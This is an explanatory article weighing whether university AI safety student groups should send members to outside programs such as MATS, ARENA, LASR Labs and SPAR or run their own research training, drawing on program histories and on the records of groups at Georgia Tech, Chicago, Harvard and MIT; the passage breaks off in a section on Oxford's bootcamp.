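# Should AI safety student groups refer members to MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs and SPAR, or train researchers themselves?

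## What are AI safety student groups, and where did the outside programs come from?

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether people misuse them or lose control of them. An AI safety student group is a university club that teaches the subject and helps members find careers in it. Its organizers are students, usually unpaid, who run the group alongside their degrees.

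A student group can introduce someone to AI safety within a term, but teaching them to do research takes longer and requires experienced supervisors, whom groups often lack. Many groups therefore rely on referral, which means encouraging promising members to apply to outside programs and helping with their applications. Outside programs are research or training programs that other organizations run, such as MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs and SPAR. The alternative is in-house research, which means projects that a group sets up and manages for its own members, and some groups do both.

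### What a group does

Most groups build their year around an intro fellowship, a reading and discussion course that usually lasts six to eight weeks. Georgia Tech's group runs a large one. Yixiong and Parv report in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that the group received more than 160 applications and ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students in the 2024–25 academic year. Each cohort met for ninety minutes a week for six weeks. The syllabus condenses a course from BlueDot Impact, an organization that teaches AI safety to the public.

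Besides the course, groups hold reading groups, talks and socials. Organizers also meet members one to one to ask about their plans and suggest what to read or apply for next. At Oxford, where students started a group in January 2022, nine speaker events drew between 24 and 73 people each, and 65 people signed up for the reading course. The organizers wrote in *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* (2022) that much of the value of the talks seemed to come from the socials afterwards. By March 2023, about a year after it began, Harvard's group had 35 members and about 50 more students in its fellowship, according to The Harvard Crimson.

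Student groups have found it easier to attract people than to keep them involved. The founders at the University of British Columbia hoped to get one to three students excited about AI safety. In their first academic year, they averaged more than 30 people per event and had more than 50 in their programs, but they found it hard to turn that interest into action, according to UBC AI Safety's *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*. Georgia Tech's organizers estimate that over 90% of their engaged members had come through the intro fellowship, but that fewer than 20% of fellows became engaged members. Yixiong and Parv advise other clubs to have something ready for people to do as soon as the fellowship ends. That could be applying to an outside program or doing research within the group.

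There were about 70 AI safety student groups in 2024. In July 2026, 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States had one, according to *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026). These figures can't show whether the number of groups grew or shrank, because the second covers only those 100 universities. Chin and Rodskog lead the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students willing to start groups. Their list of priority schools without a group includes Duke, the University of Pennsylvania, New York University and Johns Hopkins.

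They give two reasons why groups are hard to start. A founder has to speak in public and become "the AI safety person" on campus, usually alone. Organizing also takes a lot of time, and the students best suited to it tend to be busy with other ambitious plans. The second reason applies just as much to research, because a club that depends on one or two overcommitted people has few hours left for managing projects.

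### What the four programs offer

The details in the table come mostly from the programs' own calls for applicants. ARENA held its ninth round in October and November 2026, LASR Labs will run from January to April 2027, and the next MATS cohort starts on 19 January 2027. The SPAR details come from *SPAR Spring 2026* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025), the call for a round that ran from February to May. However, the length and location given for MATS are from its summer 2026 advertisement, and the description of SPAR as a volunteer program is from its 2025 *Mentor* notice.

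| Program | Purpose | Length and hours | Place | Pay | Intended participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | Engineering skills for alignment research | 4–5 weeks, full-time | London | No stipend; free travel, housing and meals | People who code well in Python and know the underlying mathematics |
| SPAR | A supervised research project | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week | Remote | Unpaid | Undergraduates through to professionals, with or without research experience |
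| LASR Labs | A technical paper by a team of 3–4 | 13 weeks, full-time | London | £15,000, plus food and flights | People hoping to join a technical safety team within a year |
| MATS | Research under an established mentor | 12 weeks, full-time | Berkeley or London | $19,200, plus housing, food and travel | Researchers and field-builders, across seven tracks |

A member who asks an organizer "which one should I apply to?" needs to know that these programs do different jobs.

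ARENA is a course that teaches the programming behind alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. An optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. Participants then spend a week building a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and studying how to interpret what happens inside it. The next week covers reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the week after that covers testing models for dangerous behavior. Participants spend much of the time working through structured exercises in pairs, and do a small research project only in the last week. ARENA publishes its materials, so a student group can use them without sending anyone to London.

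SPAR lets people do a first supervised research project alongside a degree. Its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects. Mentors set the criteria for their own projects, and some ask for particular skills. SPAR itself does not require research experience and says many successful participants had none.

LASR Labs and MATS expect participants to do research full-time. LASR participants spend a preliminary week learning about and criticizing a handful of possible projects, because the program wants to teach them to choose worthwhile questions. LASR then sorts them into teams, and each team has twelve weeks to write and submit a paper with a supervisor's help. MATS matches individual applicants with mentors based on how they rank each other. Applicants to its empirical track, which covers experimental work, first take a reasoning test and one or two assessments of research taste and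 technical skill. The coding assessment alone takes three to five hours.

People can do the programs in sequence, and some ARENA alumni have gone on to MATS or LASR Labs. Nobody has to follow a set order, though. LASR Labs has taken current undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics.

ARENA's autumn round and the winter rounds of LASR Labs and MATS overlap with term at most universities. A student in the middle of a degree would need to take leave or wait for a summer round, such as the one MATS ran from June to August 2026. Of the four programs, only SPAR fits around ordinary coursework.

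### Where the programs came from

MATS, the oldest of the four programs, began in late 2021, when the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran a six-week trial of its ML Alignment Theory Scholars program. The organizers asked discussion leaders on AGI Safety Fundamentals, a Cambridge reading course, to name promising participants, and interviewed those people. They paid each person they chose to spend ten hours a week rewriting an existing piece of alignment research more clearly and fully. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher and the only mentor, judged the results to decide who would go on to two months of original research. SERI MATS said in its December 2021 announcement that it aimed to help people move from a finished reading group to part-time or full-time work on alignment problems. Student groups face the same gap between reading and work when an intro fellowship ends.

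The pilot had five participants, including Ryan Kidd, now the program's co-executive director. Kidd told Jacob Haimes in a 2026 podcast interview that the first organizers, Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop, took his suggestions and then asked for help with the next round. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, was an early backer and recommended three grants totaling $195,000 for the program. MATS has university roots, but it is a doubtful example of in-house research because it recruited through a Cambridge course, not from a Stanford club's members.

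LASR Labs has a closer tie to a student group. The Oxford organizers ran supervised student projects called "Labs", and they valued the format because it took only about an hour a week of an expert's time. Open Philanthropy gave their group, OxAI Safety Hub, £10,540. A separate organization, AI Safety Hub, started soon after, directed by Julia Karbing. Open Philanthropy gave it $203,959 for start-up costs and its first contractors, and later £37,359 for its "Safety Labs" program, which matched students with mentors.

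By summer 2023 AI Safety Hub was running Labs as a 12-week program. Participants were unpaid because of a lack of funds, and could work part-time or full-time. The 22 participants worked on five projects in teams of four or five, each supervised by a senior researcher. When the organization reported on the round, three teams had had papers accepted at workshops and two had papers under review. One participant, Felix Hofstätter, is now listed as a supervisor at LASR Labs.

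LASR Labs described itself in later calls for applicants as "previously run as AI Safety Hub Labs", so that link is certain. The evidence linking AI Safety Hub to the Oxford club is circumstantial. Both used the name Labs for small research teams with a senior supervisor, and the Oxford group's contact address was an AI Safety Hub address. The London program therefore very likely descends from the Oxford one. The commitment has grown from student projects that needed an hour of a supervisor's time each week to a full-time position with a £15,000 stipend.

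ARENA came about differently, as a technical training program founded by Callum McDougall. Open Philanthropy first supported it in February 2023, and by April McDougall was advertising for applicants. One learner's online notes, *ARENA*, trace the course to MLAB, a machine learning bootcamp at the research organization Redwood Research. The notes are thin evidence for the exact lineage, but nothing in ARENA's early record points to a student group. MLAB has a small place in the history of referral, however. The Oxford organizers reported with some pride that at least two people at the summer 2022 bootcamp had never come across AI safety before attending the club's events that spring.

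### SPAR and the case for pooling

SPAR is the clearest example of a student project that became an outside program. The name was first used for the Supervised Program in Alignment Research at Stanford AI Alignment, a student group. Gabe Mukobi and Aaron Scher gave the program's materials to students at Berkeley, who kept the name, borrowed heavily from the materials, and also took ideas from Oxford's program.

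In spring 2023, the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (2023) brought together 12 researchers and 38 participants, from UC Berkeley and elsewhere. The researchers led 11 listed projects, with an average of three or four participants each. One team reviewed the literature on how to describe computations abstractly, another looked for hidden behavior planted in small models, and a third worked on open-source software to build research engineering skills. Although UC Berkeley is one of the strongest computer science universities in the world, only three of the 12 mentors were affiliated with it. Four were connected with MATS, and the other five worked at Redwood Research, FAR AI or Anthropic.

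The organizers then argued that groups should pool this work. They started from the view that a group exists to produce "counterfactual" researchers, people who would not otherwise have entered the field. Introductory courses had become standard across universities, but technically strong students had no equally standard next step. The Berkeley organizers thought research was a good candidate because many of the best students preferred it to other activities, it might produce useful results, and it would show who had promise.

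Other groups had tried small research programs and generally reported that they lacked organizers with enough time and mentors to guide and check the projects. A shared program could ease both shortages. One team of administrators would do the work that each club had been doing separately, and mentors would have a single place to offer a project. MATS relied mostly on well-established researchers, but the shared program's organizers wanted to widen the pool of mentors because they thought graduate students and some MATS participants could supervise undergraduates well. Mentors would decide how many students to take and how to select them, and they could be more selective because applicants would come from many universities.

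The organizers based this forecast on one semester. They expected the model to grow if the application process could pick out capable students and the administrators had the resources to help mentors manage projects. They also acknowledged that parts of the first round had run less well than they should have.

SPAR did grow. Groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford organized the fall 2023 round together, and Sett reported 18 projects in its first wave, with a second wave to come. By the time agucova (2024) invited mentors for spring 2025 in *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!*, SPAR was a remote program covering governance as well as technical research. Kairos, a nonprofit that also supports student groups, has run it since the spring 2025 round. Spring 2026 had more than 130 projects, about twelve times the number on Berkeley's 2023 list. These counts show that mentors were willing to take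 part, but they are weak evidence of how much the students learned.

Student groups built SPAR when they ran short of time and mentors for their own research, and the same is very probably true of LASR Labs. Referring members to these two programs is therefore partly a way to continue in-house research with more staff and a wider choice of supervisors. In return, the club gives up control over admission. When the Oxford and Stanford groups ran their own projects, their organizers could take a chance on a beginner they knew. In a shared program, a mentor makes that decision and compares the beginner with applicants from everywhere else.

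## Why are organizers advised to refer members to outside programs?

The clearest written form of the advice is *AI Safety University Organizing*, a set of "early takeaways from thirteen groups" that Agustín Covarrubias and a co-author who posts as Ovic published on 2 October 2024. Covarrubias had led support for AI safety groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and now co-directs Kairos. *AI Safety University Organizing* reports that organizers generally agreed on referring members to SPAR, MATS or MARS (a part-time mentored research program based in Cambridge, England), which would let groups spend their time on activities that only they can run. The advice does not mention ARENA or LASR Labs.

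### How the organizers reached this view

In June 2024, 13 current and prospective organizers from nine universities met to discuss what groups are for and how they could help each other. They considered writing a guide together, but decided each group should first write its own account so that people would not just repeat one another's opinions. Covarrubias and Ovic asked organizers at 11 universities for about two pages each and received documents from seven. In August, around 15 organizers attended a structured discussion at OASIS 3.0, a workshop for people who run AI safety groups. They voted on 21 claims based mainly on those documents, then discussed eight of them.

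Covarrubias and Ovic report a consensus on referral, but there is no count of how many people agreed. None of the 21 claims put to a vote was about referral, though four of the votes are relevant to whether a group should train researchers itself.

| Claim put to the vote | Agreed | Disagreed | Wanted to discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research projects are generally a good activity after an intro fellowship | 7 | 5 | 6 |
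| Bootcamps like ARENA ask too much of students to be worth running in a university group | 3.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Groups should run bootcamps as a few long, intense sessions, not short weekly ones | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Most groups do too little outreach to faculty | 8 | 3 | 7 |

Covarrubias and Ovic wrote that groups that had tried in-house research had "at most mixed success", but in the vote, a narrow majority still thought research projects were a good next step for members. Their takeaway is that research projects are valuable when good mentors are around, and they marked it "Uncertain", the lowest of their three confidence labels.

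The summary's heading on bootcamps, again marked "Uncertain", is that programs like ARENA "aren't well suited for university groups", but more organizers rejected that view than accepted it. They also voted against two other "Uncertain" headings, one favoring hands-on content in introductory courses (7 to 2.5) and the other favoring selecting people for talent over motivation (9 to 3). The "Uncertain" headings are therefore best read as claims that organizers disputed, and a group that wants to run a local course with ARENA's materials need not treat the one on bootcamps as advice against it.

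The number of voters was also very small. If one person had changed sides, the vote on research projects would have been a tie and the vote on bootcamps would have gone the other way. Covarrubias and Ovic called the takeaways "rough early guesses".

### Mentors and time

One reason to refer members to outside programs is that mentors are scarce. Beginners need someone to tell them whether a question is worth asking and whether their experiment can answer it. Some organizers argued that student groups have no particular advantage in teaching basic research skills unless they have highly skilled graduate students. Berkeley's organizers had earlier cited the shortage of mentors as a reason to pool projects. A shared program can now gather far more mentors than any club. In *What I'm currently up to* (2026), Covarrubias counted more than 120 mentors and 400 participants in SPAR's spring 2026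 round.

This reason is much stronger for a club with no researchers nearby than for one with several willing doctoral students. Most organizers at the workshop found graduate students hard to attract. Some suggested that the best way to involve them was to offer them a leadership or mentoring role, such as running a research team. A group that sends all its members elsewhere for research can't offer them a team to run, and may find it even harder to recruit the mentors it lacks.

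The organizers' time is another constraint. They were very confident that a group does better with a few well-run programs than with many that get little attention. Research projects need months of supervision. An ARENA-style course needs someone who can help participants fix their code, and the organizers advised running one only if someone in the group is confident of doing that.

Some groups have had much more capacity. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* lists what worked for the organizers at both universities. Several organizers worked mostly full-time, the leaders and discussion facilitators had direct experience of safety research, and the Harvard group had an office. A club run by two undergraduates alongside their classes can't copy that. Chin and Rodskog are considering giving new groups some of their own time, or that of volunteers from other groups, just to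 get them started.

Money is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Kairos's Pathfinder fellowship for group organizers helps pay for "everything from compute to speaker events to pizza". Kairos gives each group $500 to start with and more once the organizers have drafted a budget. However, only some graduate students can receive a stipend for their time, so the fellowship doesn't pay undergraduate organizers for the hours they spend managing a research project.

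### Faculty labs

Some organizers also argued that universities often give undergraduates a better first experience of research than a student group can. This is plausible, because a professor's lab usually has a supervisor who has trained beginners before and a project already under way. But Covarrubias and Ovic do not compare students who started in labs with those who started in student groups. A lab may also have nothing to do with AI safety, so the student would learn how to run experiments but not which questions matter in the field.

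It is also an argument for sending members to a professor on their own campus, which is different from sending them to SPAR or MATS. Members can do both, and a semester of lab work would probably help them prepare for MATS's tests of technical skill. Organizers need to know the faculty to make these referrals, and they voted 8 to 3 that most groups were not doing enough about that. *Advice for AI safety university group organizers*, a post from early 2025, suggests telling professors about relevant funding, inviting them to speak, or visiting their office hours if they don't answer emails.

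### What only a local group can do

The last part of the argument is that outside programs can't replace a group's work on campus. A program in London or Berkeley is unlikely to reach a first-year student who has never heard of AI safety, or to persuade a hesitant student to apply.

The best numbers on this come from a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving, which funds many of these groups and programs. Asya Bergal, who works on its training and recruitment grants, published the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Her team asked people working on global catastrophic risks, or likely to do so, to list the four most important influences on their careers. Of the 329 respondents, 82 (25%) named a university group, the most common answer. Six (2%) named SERI MATS, and seven named MLAB or REMIX, two Redwood Research bootcamps.

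These figures do not show that a club does more for its members than MATS does for its fellows. The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and small, so few respondents could have taken part. Many more people had been to a university group. The university group category probably also includes many effective altruism clubs since, as Bergal notes, more people came to AI safety through that movement before 2023.

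Bergal also acknowledges that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do this kind of work, and that people answering a funder's survey may have thought first of the projects it funds. The respondents were people who had entered the field or seemed likely to, so an organizer can't use the survey to estimate what share of a club's members end up in AI safety. It is fair evidence that university groups were a common way into the field in the early 2020s, but little evidence of how well they work today. The founders at the University of British Columbia had little evidence about their own participants' careers, and UBC AI Safety described the apparent effect as "significant but not huge".

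In Bergal's experience, programs and events can change people's careers even when they aren't exceptional, whereas written or video content has to be very good to reach many people. This favors this division of labor, because student organizers can run a decent retreat without being experts, but supervising a research project well is harder without experience.

### How a referral works in practice

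Bergal also published accounts of how individuals came to work in the field. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety club and made most of his close friends there. At a retreat for the Harvard and MIT groups, he met Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, and applied to MATS after talking to him. Kaufman did MATS at Redwood, took time off from his degree and has worked there since. He thinks he probably owes the job to a conversation with Shlegeris at the retreat, but that he also needed the internship to get it.

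Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, arrived at Harvard before it had a formal AI safety group. He joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. He later went to a long workshop in California, took part in REMIX and applied for an internship at Redwood. Wu gives much of the credit to students in the Harvard group, who "made sure to bump me to apply to things" and seemed to believe in him. He later became the group's director.

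In both cases, someone in the group knew the student well enough to judge what they were ready for, and kept encouraging them or introduced them to a researcher. That helps much more than posting a link to SPAR's application form in a group chat. Someone in Oxford's effective altruism group similarly told Catherine Brewer, now a grant-maker in AI governance, to apply for a summer research fellowship. In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, organizers Khire, yix and colleagues (2026) also urge groups to look deliberately for promising people in the intro fellowship and put a lot of effort into them.

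While at Harvard, Max Nadeau learned practical machine learning skills through the researcher Stephen Casper. A contact at a retreat then offered him a job as a teaching assistant at Redwood's bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. The job led to an internship. Nadeau's case suggests that some local training can help students take up outside opportunities.

Bergal chose these four people because they now do work she considers valuable, and she describes the selection as partly cherry-picked. Nobody collected the stories of students who applied with a club's encouragement and were rejected by every program. Three of the four also studied at Harvard, where the group had unusually good connections. The accounts show how referral can work, but not how often it does.

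### What the support organizations advise

People planning support for groups had considered referral before the thirteen-group text appeared. In *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, Covarrubias (2023) planned a mentoring program for organizers and wanted to combine it with technical training. He suggested either connecting organizers with existing courses or setting up a course for each cohort, and did not choose between them. He also proposed a central library of advice. The Centre for Effective Altruism then opened a resource center for AI safety groups, covering the basics, strategy and logistics. It adapted some of the articles from work by Nikola Jurković, who had written a guide for university groups.

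Kairos now does most of the work of supporting organizers. When it launched in October 2024, it took on SPAR and the mentoring program for organizers. In July 2025 it took over the funding of AI safety groups from Open Philanthropy and combined it with the mentoring in a program called Pathfinder. Pathfinder's fall 2025 round had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, according to Kairos. By September 2026 the program was supporting more than 100 organizers a semester.

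Kairos divides its own work between Pathfinder, which supports campus groups, and SPAR, which provides research mentoring. But in its public descriptions of Pathfinder, Kairos does not tell groups to leave research to SPAR. It promises to help organizers run ambitious programs and help their members gain skills, and it mentions access to the resource center.

Kairos therefore advises and funds the groups that refer students, and also runs one of the programs that receive them, so it has an interest in a steady supply of applicants. The day before applications for SPAR's fall 2026 round closed, Covarrubias asked readers to spread the word because around 67 projects had fewer than 20 applications. Kairos had separated from the Centre for Effective Altruism by mid-2024. That year, about three weeks after Covarrubias and Ovic published the advice to send students to SPAR, Kairos announced that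 it would run the program.

The advice may still be right. Other organizations run MATS and MARS, and Berkeley's organizers argued for pooling research projects before Kairos existed. But neither Kairos nor its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is an independent judge of whether SPAR is better than a club's own project. Coefficient Giving has committed $50 million to Kairos over two years, also funds MATS and university groups, and carried out the 2023 survey. An organizer deciding between referral and in-house research should also ask former participants, and mentors with no stake in the program.

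Kairos also wants to make referral more systematic. Kairos (2026), the announcement of the new funding, describes Talent Commons, a database that lets programs and employers share information about participants and applicants. Some US organizations are already testing it, and candidates can see their own profiles and opt out. If the database spreads, a good recommendation may depend less on whether a student's organizer knows someone at Redwood or MATS.

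### Advice for a short deadline

Most of the ideas in the early-2025 post mentioned above, *Advice for AI safety university group organizers*, were collected at the next OASIS workshop, in January 2025. The post starts from the possibility that AI will soon be able to do almost all remote work, including alignment research. If so, groups have only a few years to help people become useful, and the post advises them to concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years.

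The author advises organizers who already do good research to protect that time rather than trade full-time research for more organizing, because the most impactful careers to come out of AI safety groups have often been those of the organizers themselves. This supports referral, since managing beginners' projects takes time away from research. Yet the author also recommends running selective local courses for highly skilled participants, with material borrowed from BlueDot Impact and ARENA. This recommendation fits the OASIS 3.0 vote on bootcamps better than it fits the heading above it. Such a course takes less work from an organizer than original research does, because the exercises are already written. Yixiong and Parv explain that Georgia Tech's group chose this option partly because ARENA has limited capacity.

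One of the forecasts behind the post came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known AI forecaster. He gave the change he was forecasting a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2027, including a 19% chance of happening in 2025, but 2025 ended without it. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, but they have not made human safety researchers obsolete.

A commenter objected that the author overstated the advantage of graduate students. The commenter argued that people with little experience in AI safety have often produced some of its best work, and that undergraduates will often look more promising over a two-year period. The author welcomed this point because undergraduates are easier for groups to involve.

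Kairos has since moved toward the commenter's view. It used to estimate that the most promising people in its programs needed one to three years to start having an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. This estimate is Kairos's own and covers only roughly the top 10% of SPAR participants and the top 30% of Pathfinder participants. Kairos attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, which has led some people to drop out of university to work on AI safety. The shorter time is therefore only weak evidence that the training has improved.

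One commenter on Bergal's post doubted that training beginners in research is worthwhile, guessing that about half of the people who started serious work on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. The commenter would therefore put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment. If the guess is right, it weakens the case for a beginner's first project at SPAR as much as for one in a student group.

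## What happened when groups trained researchers themselves?

The fullest record comes from Georgia Tech, where organizers published reports on two successive years. In spring 2025 they started their own study groups and research projects, and by July 2026 most of that work had stalled. Yet more than 15 members had found paid fellowships or full-time jobs in AI safety since the first report. Some other universities have had better results from local training, usually with more help than a student club can expect.

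### Georgia Tech's study groups

The study groups began in late March 2025 and worked through ARENA's public exercises. Yixiong and Parv said they hadn't simply sent members to ARENA because its capacity was limited and the course seemed to be aimed at working professionals who wanted to change careers. Eight people had joined by the time of the first report, and most of them planned to become AI safety researchers after graduating. The organizers found the materials extremely useful, but attendance at online meetings was a constant problem. They planned to meet in person the next semester and provide food.

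About 40 people eventually took part in study groups run by Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative. Only two of them still work with the initiative, which has ended the groups. Participants were supposed to keep one another on schedule, and organizers mentored only those who asked. The organizers concluded that "a demanding curriculum just cannot be hosted in a low contact way".

The figure measures how many people stayed with the club, not how many learned something. Some of the 40 may have graduated or taken their new skills to a lab. Easier programs lose people too. The technical cohorts of Georgia Tech's intro fellowship, for example, shrank by about half. But the organizers knew the participants and still thought the results were too poor to continue, and their judgment is better evidence than the number alone.

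The organizers now run single-topic workshops of two to three hours. One on AI security drew 22 people from the intro fellowship. They are also helping ARENA write shorter exercises on topics such as attacks on language models. They think the workshops achieve about as much for motivated people as the study groups did, with far fewer resources, but they give no figures. Nobody can learn research engineering in an afternoon, so similar results would probably mean that the study groups achieved little.

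### Georgia Tech's research projects

Until 2025, only the most involved members, mostly organizers, did research. According to Yixiong and Parv, no professors were actively interested in AI safety, and SPAR quickly filled with applicants. So the organizers tried using faculty as mentors and experienced organizers as research managers, who help a team stay on track. More than 30 students answered a call for researchers in April 2025, and six projects were under way that summer.

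The second report also describes six projects. The organizers expected only two to produce something publishable, and both took far longer than they should have. *AI Safety University Organizing* had reported a similarly mixed record for other groups.

These may be the same six projects, since both reports give that number and mention managers from the group. But in the second report, the organizers say they supplied the ideas, sorted people into teams and acted as mentors, whereas faculty were supposed to mentor the summer projects. Two out of six is therefore not a reliable success rate for projects with faculty mentors.

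The organizers also tried short research sprints. They asked people to read SPAR's project page, pick a few mentors and propose ideas or follow-ups to the mentors' work. Participants then spent one or two weeks on the research, and the organizers offered to help them contact outside mentors. Nobody continued a project independently.

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative names several causes:

- Participants and the organizers managing them said they did not have enough time. This was the main reason the six projects struggled.
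- Students could easily say yes to a project and then do little work, so the projects did not select the best people.
- Few faculty members work on AI safety problems.
- Most people who finish the intro fellowship are not yet ready for a program like MATS.

A weak research culture may also be part of the explanation, although the organizers do not say so. Research culture means the mentors, habits, standards and feedback that help newcomers learn to do research well. The sprints are the best evidence for this. Participants could start from working researchers' ideas and were offered introductions, so a shortage of ideas does not explain why they all stopped. But none had a supervisor who had already agreed to read their results and tell them what to try next. A beginner in a good lab gets that guidance every week and also sees how more experienced people deal with failed experiments.

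Lack of time could explain the same results, and it is the simpler explanation. A group could fix that by moving projects to the summer, but a full-time summer project without a capable mentor might still make no progress. Georgia Tech's reports don't show which problem was bigger.

The group did finish one earlier project. The organizers chose about 12 members, who responded to two federal requests for information on AI policy in about three weeks. This was easier than original research because the government had set the questions and the deadline. The project also brought in public policy students and faculty for the first time and led to a permanent governance working group.

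### Where Georgia Tech's successes came from

The 15 or more placements included positions at MATS, METR (which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities) and the Horizon Fellowship. There is little evidence that the study groups or the six projects led to these placements. The organizers give more credit to individual conversations. In one case, Yixiong had dinner with Parv and made him an organizer over the following week. Parv later did the Astra fellowship and is now METR's chief of staff.

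The organizers also say almost everyone who completed a competitive fellowship had shown an early interest in AI safety. The placements may therefore partly reflect who joined the group rather than what it taught them.

Members have also published 13 papers at top conferences in two years, according to an April 2026 news article from Georgia Tech. Some members do research by joining someone else's project. Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student in the group, has recruited many of its undergraduates for his own work and considers the club "like a third lab". Ishan Khire joined as a first-year student and, through people he met there, began working with a computing professor on predicting protein structures. The article does not give separate counts for papers from club projects and papers that members wrote in labs or outside programs, so the 13 papers do not contradict the organizers' poor opinion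 of their own projects.

Georgia Tech's group is now putting more effort into working with faculty. In 2025–26 its organizers met individually with about eight new professors. These meetings led to several projects, including a collaboration with the interpretability company Goodfire, and more than six faculty members promised to contribute to an AI safety research center. If the center opens, future members could join supervised research on campus without the club having to run it.

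### Chicago's case for first projects

An organizer at the University of Chicago was more optimistic in a comment on the report by Yixiong and Parv. Chicago's group also used experienced organizers as research managers, which the organizer called "overall successful". Projects usually still needed an outside mentor, but not much of the mentor's time.

The commenter's main argument was that a university group could do something valuable by giving a first project to students who are unlikely to get into SPAR, such as an impressive first-year with no research experience. SPAR was also becoming more competitive. The commenter estimated that a first project could bring these students about a year closer to being qualified for a job at an AI safety organization, though the whole path would still take at least three years. The commenter admitted to being biased on this point because they thought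 very fast AI progress was much less likely than most organizers did.

Georgia Tech's organizers replied that they wanted to reserve first projects for the best people, who often gain most by joining a highly competent team. They also doubted that many students needed a first experience of research, guessing that fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who sought research with the group had no previous exposure to technical research. They thought it more valuable to help someone publish their first work related to AI safety.

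The 5% estimate is a reasonable objection at Georgia Tech, but it covers only students who came forward. First-years with no experience may assume that a research project is not for them. A student may also have spent a semester in a lab without learning to choose a question or plan an experiment. However, the Chicago commenter gave no number of projects, participants or papers, so "overall successful" is only one organizer's opinion. Georgia Tech's organizers said at the time that they were trying the same approach and that it was too soon to judge.

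Chicago also has unusual local support. The university's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) runs a ten-week summer fellowship with research managers and its own workspace. *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* lists a $10,000 stipend, housing and meals for fellows, plus $4,000 for computing for those on technical projects. XLab expects fellows to know the field already, and technical fellows to have completed ARENA or similar material, so the fellowship is not meant for beginners. But a student who has done a first project with the club can apply for this more advanced work on the same campus.

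### Should a group become a research club?

Some field-builders have suggested making research the main attraction of student groups. Their model is ML @ Berkeley, a machine learning club at UC Berkeley. At the time of the proposal, about 50 students each spent 15 hours a week on its projects and courses. Nobody was paid, including the organizers, and the club accepted around 7% of applicants. Its projects often led to published papers.

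The person who proposed this had handled marketing for Columbia University's effective altruism group. The group's posters invited students to talk about AI and drew applicants, but not talented machine learning students. This person thought that ambitious students want to build their careers and work with other ambitious people, so a group should offer them projects and skills. Discussion could still matter more for people interested in conceptual research.

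This model addresses one of Georgia Tech's problems, because students who have got through a selective application and expect to work 15 hours a week are less likely to agree casually and then disappear. But a club can reject 93% of its applicants only if many strong students apply.

Oxford's organizers worried that many machine learning students would join just to get a research project, without caring about safety. The group might then train people for capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. Oxford therefore ran its research projects after a reading course on AI safety. The proposal's alternative first step was a technical training program, during which organizers could find out how much participants cared about the risks.

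Other groups' experience gives the Oxford organizers some support. In a comment on *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, one of the Harvard and MIT organizers said that many people who came to their research program were excited about AI but did not care much about safety. The University of Southern California group added coding assignments to its introductory course, and one of its founders said participants seemed to prefer them to the conceptual material. But a good share of the group's members remained unconvinced that advanced AI could threaten human survival this century.

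A reading course can help with this, but it does not show who will finish a project. Georgia Tech also had an intro fellowship, and its projects still suffered from people who agreed to take part but did little work. A group probably needs to test for both, for example by asking applicants to complete a small piece of research before it gives them a mentor.

### Harvard and MIT

The Harvard and MIT groups had much more expertise to draw on, but their first attempt at in-house research was also disappointing. In fall 2022 they matched 20 undergraduates and graduate students with research mentors. They planned the program late and started it at the end of October, so most participants did little research. Most full members were too busy to take part.

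One organizer guessed that there were six to ten projects, with one to three students each, and that almost none of the participants had done research before. The organizer thought the projects were valuable mostly for learning, except when a student was effectively assisting with a mentor's existing project. When pitching some of the projects, the organizer told students that the results would probably not be useful for alignment.

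The organizer advised the Southern California group not to start a research program without experienced mentors, because students would gain little from projects they invented themselves, and a badly supervised project might put them off AI safety altogether. The organizer thought teaching machine learning skills was almost as valuable and much easier to do well. Georgia Tech's study groups suggest that it is harder when participants mostly have to teach themselves. The organizer agreed with the Chicago commenter that mentors need not give much time, and thought an hour a week with a team was plenty.

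AISST (2024), the Harvard group, later listed more than 24 papers and policy works that members had released since June of that year, many with substantial contributions from undergraduates. MIT AI Alignment counts 43 papers by members and alumni.

These totals don't measure in-house training. The Harvard list includes work by doctoral students, a postdoc and a former postdoc who had moved to the AI company Anthropic, as well as three papers on MRI scans. Nikola Jurković's work on testing AI models came from an internship at METR, so it is a better example of what members can do at an outside organization. But Jurković and Gabriel Wu, who led the group at the time, also analyzed a survey of 326 Harvard undergraduates about AI's influence on their studies and careers. Student groups are well placed to do this kind of research, which requires access to students more than expert supervision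 or a lot of computing power.

Harvard students can now also get supervised research experience in class. The university's course *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) ended with original student projects, including one on how a model can pick up hidden traits from another model's apparently unrelated data.

### Oxford's ARBOx and Cambridge's MARS

The Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford (ARBOx) is a useful comparison with Georgia Tech's study groups because it also uses ARENA's material. The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) runs it full-time for two weeks. Participants have lectures in the morning and program in pairs in the afternoon, with help from teaching assistants. They build a small language model from scratch and replicate published research.

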